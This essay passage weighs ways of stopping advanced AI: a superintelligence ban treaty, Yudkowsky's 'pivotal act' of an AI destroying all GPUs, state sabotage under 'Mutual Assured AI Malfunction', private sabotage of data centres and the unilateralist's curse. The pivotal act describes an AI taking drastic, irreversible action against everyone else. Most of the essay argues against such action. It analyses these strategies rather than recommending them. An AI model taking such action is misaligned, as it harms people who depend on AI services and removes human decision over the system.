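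The companies want looser measures. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reports that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has also described raising limits on AI's intelligence step by step as safety methods improve, whereas Sanders wants a permanent ceiling.

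*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards. But each company decides for itself when that has happened, and a company that stops first loses customers to the others. This is a good reason to want a law, even for a company that sincerely wants to slow down.

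### An enforcer nobody can remove

An authority able to stop AI development everywhere would know where the chips are, who uses them and what the leading researchers are working on. It might use that knowledge to stay in power, causing the lock-in that the halt was meant to prevent.

Comparisons with nuclear inspection understate this danger. Nuclear inspectors can monitor uranium at enrichment plants and power stations without looking into the homes that use the electricity. AI chips do many kinds of work for many customers, so an inspector who has to know what a chip is doing may also have to see what its customers are doing. Leaders who are already weakening their countries' courts and elections would find such access useful.

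Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their treaty could serve authoritarian ends, but think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with hardly any public oversight. They argue that a halt would give societies time to build institutions that could prevent such concentrated control. To limit abuse of the treaty, Scher and colleagues would divide control among several states, define the treaty authority's powers narrowly and make its work transparent. They also note that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research. This shows that the powers are feasible, but it will not reassure people who think governments abuse their existing powers.

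Their comparison also assumes that superintelligence is coming. Someone who thinks it is impossible, or a century away, would be risking an entrenched authority for very little benefit.

A better defence of the treaty is that it probably would not last for ever without AGI. The lasting institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe also starts with an agreement among most of the world's powers, but it needs AGI to last. If a treaty really stopped AI short of AGI, its enforcers would have to rely on officials who retire and soldiers who may refuse orders. They might still hold on for decades, helped by the surveillance that existing models make possible.

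This defence fails if the enforcers cheat. They would hold most of the world's chips in a few known places, and Scher and colleagues accept that a country that broke the treaty might build ASI quickly because the chips would still exist. The main protection would be rivalry between the United States and China, since each would watch the other for cheating. Other countries would be less well protected if the two decided to share the advantage.

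Suppose that, in the two-period model with p still at 30%, leaving services running cuts C0 from 100 to 20 and the halt still prevents the same loss. The halt would then be better than plain waiting as long as the chance of a permanent authority stayed below about 1.4%, compared with 0.6% for dismantling. A narrower halt can therefore be better than waiting even if its enforcer is slightly more dangerous.

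An expiry date would help, but the draft treaty has none. It would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, and the council that judged this would lose its power if it decided the danger had passed. If the treaty lapsed every ten years unless members renewed it, they would have to justify it again each time, but cheats would have a date to prepare for. Renewal can also become a formality. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

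### Pivotal acts

Before he argued for a treaty, Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the first group able to build a powerful AI safely would have to use it for a "pivotal act", an action large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used for AI. He used it to illustrate the scale of action needed, not as his plan.

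The reasoning is that other developers will be only months behind and at least one will be careless, so if governments do not stop them, the careful group must. Yudkowsky also saw a problem with his idea, since an AI weak enough to be safe would probably be too weak to do anything pivotal.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that the plan would do damage long before anyone carried it out. A company that intends to shut down its rivals by force gives them, and their governments, a reason to distrust it, race it or attack it. People inside the company would have to trust colleagues who were willing to impose their will on the whole world. Critch would rather a company demonstrate the danger using what it had learned, and then leave the decision about restrictions to others.

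Critch's alternative is slower and works only if governments listen, and Yudkowsky was pessimistic that they would. But Critch's point about intentions does not depend on governments being wise, because even foolish ones will react to a threat.

Destroying all the GPUs, as in the example, would also harm people who depend on AI. The hospital's software runs on similar chips. Nearly every AI service in the world would stop without notice, and nobody could restart them for years. For patients, this would be about the worst kind of shutdown, even if the group that ordered it was right about the danger.

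### Sabotage between states

States could also stop each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through AI. A threatened state would sabotage the rival's project first, covertly if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Because each state would know this, none would try to race ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues that it already describes the situation. To make it more stable, the paper proposes that states explain what would provoke them and build data centres away from cities.

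The appeal of this is that it needs little trust and no world authority. A threat that works also harms nobody.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack. Here, a state would have to strike first, based on a guess about how far a rival's research had got. If it guessed wrongly, it would have started a war over an ordinary training run. David Abecassis, a co-author of the treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that waiting for AI to begin improving itself may leave too little time to respond, so states would have to agree on earlier and clearer limits. Those limits would need inspectors, which would make the arrangement more like the treaty.

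Sabotage would also hurt people outside the dispute. A data centre that trains a new model may also run services for hospitals in a dozen countries, and those hospitals would get no warning. Keeping training separate from essential services would reduce this harm. But a government that feared an attack might deliberately combine them so that rivals would hesitate to strike, and this dependence would also make the AI harder to stop.

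Under the treaty, too, members could eventually use force to disrupt a violator's project, and Barnett thinks a restraint scheme may need this as a last resort. But the violator would first have known the rule, had a chance to dispute the charge and faced milder penalties.

### Sabotage by private persons

Someone who believes a machine will kill everyone may feel entitled to destroy it. The usual moral defence is that people may use force to protect others if the danger is grave and imminent, nothing milder would work, the harm is proportionate and the attempt is likely to succeed. Andreas Malm made a related case for the climate movement in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), defending property damage that does not harm people.

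The argument fails on most of these conditions when it is applied to AI that others depend on. An outsider cannot know which hospitals use a data centre, so nobody can promise that damaging it will spare people. An attack is also unlikely to succeed, because the company has copies and its competitors have similar models. Milder methods are available, since legislators are debating bans and nearly half of the public in several countries tells pollsters it wants a pause. An attack would probably turn some of those people against the cause, and it would give governments an excuse to treat peaceful critics as a security threat. Even Yudkowsky, who in 2023 urged states to be ready to destroy illegal data centres from the air, has rejected violence by individuals.

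Refusing to take part is much easier to defend. An engineer who resigns, or who tells the public about a danger and accepts the legal consequences, mainly puts herself at risk. She leaves the decision about the system to people who can hear both sides.

### The unilateralist's curse

All these lone actors share a problem that arises even when their motives are good, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose that stopping an AI system would do more harm than good, and that ten well-meaning actors can each force it to stop. Each studies the evidence separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a shutdown is right. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them shuts the system down. With 30 such actors, the chance is about 96%.

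The outcome therefore depends on whoever is most alarmed, however sensible the others are. Real actors read the same papers and talk to the same people, so their mistakes are not fully independent. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be 10%. The true figure is presumably between that and the figure for fully independent mistakes.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest three remedies. The actors can share their evidence before anyone acts, although secrecy may prevent this. An actor can also reason like a careful bidder at an auction, who knows that the winner has often overestimated the prize. If only one actor in ten wants a shutdown, that actor should suspect a mistake in their own judgment. The last remedy is to defer to the group, by acting only if most of the others would or by leaving the decision to an institution with the authority to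 make it. An actor who defers may have to leave a system running while still believing that it should be shut down.

Deferring to the group is risky because the group may miss a real danger. The table is based on two invented figures. Each of the ten recognises a harmful system 60% of the time, and one system in 20 is harmful.

| Actors who must agree | Chance of stopping a good system | Chance of stopping a harmful one | Share of shutdowns that are right |
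|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 3 | 7% | 99% | 43% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 63% | over 99% |

Requiring three actors to agree would prevent most mistaken shutdowns and hardly any necessary ones. Requiring a majority would prevent nearly all mistaken shutdowns but leave more than a third of the harmful systems running. A sensible rule might require three votes to pause a system for a week and six to dismantle it.

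Who belongs to the group also matters. Ten researchers who share an outlook can agree and still be wrong. Even if their agreement makes the decision more accurate, it gives the patients no reason to accept their authority.

### When anyone can release a system

The same arithmetic applies to releasing AI. If ten developers each have a model that nobody ought to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, there is again a 65% chance that at least one of them releases its model. Developers also profit from release, which may make the mistake more likely. If each had a 20% chance of making it, the chance of a release would rise to 89%.

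Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep quiet about experiments showing that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway, and the attempt at secrecy failed.

Dependence can spread in the same way. If nine suppliers refused to sell software that leads hospitals to dismiss their radiologists, the tenth would get all the orders. A voluntary slowdown is just as fragile. If ten companies each independently have a 90% chance of keeping their promise, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 35%.

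A defender of unilateral shutdowns can build on this. The systems in use today may reflect the judgement of the least cautious developer, and the group may never have approved of them, so deferring to the group need not mean leaving them running. If most experts and most of the public would have kept a system off the market, the person who stops it is arguably carrying out the group's wishes. There may also be no time to consult the group before a release becomes permanent.

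But a second set of unchecked decisions does not correct the first. Suppose that 95 of 100 possible systems are good and five are harmful, and that developers release all the good ones. If there are ten developers and each errs 10% of the time, about three of the harmful systems will be released too. If any one of ten other actors with the same error rate can then force a shutdown, they will almost certainly stop those three, along with about 62 of the good ones. Someone who thinks that a single harmful system could end civilisation might accept even that loss. But patients who relied on the 62 good systems would have reason to object, since they had no part in releasing any system. Developers who expected sabotage would also hide their systems and keep more copies, which would make a lawful shutdown harder later.

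It would be better to prevent careless releases by requiring more than one party to approve them. The Sanders-Casar bill would require federal approval before deployment. If a developer and an official each wrongly approve harmful models 10% of the time, independently, both will approve a given harmful model 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten harmful models is released then falls from 65% to about 10%.

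Acting alone is easier to excuse when the actor has authority over the system and others can quickly undo the decision. A developer may stop training its own model without asking anyone. A data centre operator that finds a customer's system attacking other networks may reasonably disconnect it at once, tell the customer and the authorities, and let them decide within hours whether to reconnect it. If there is time, though, the operator should first check whether a hospital is using the same machines.
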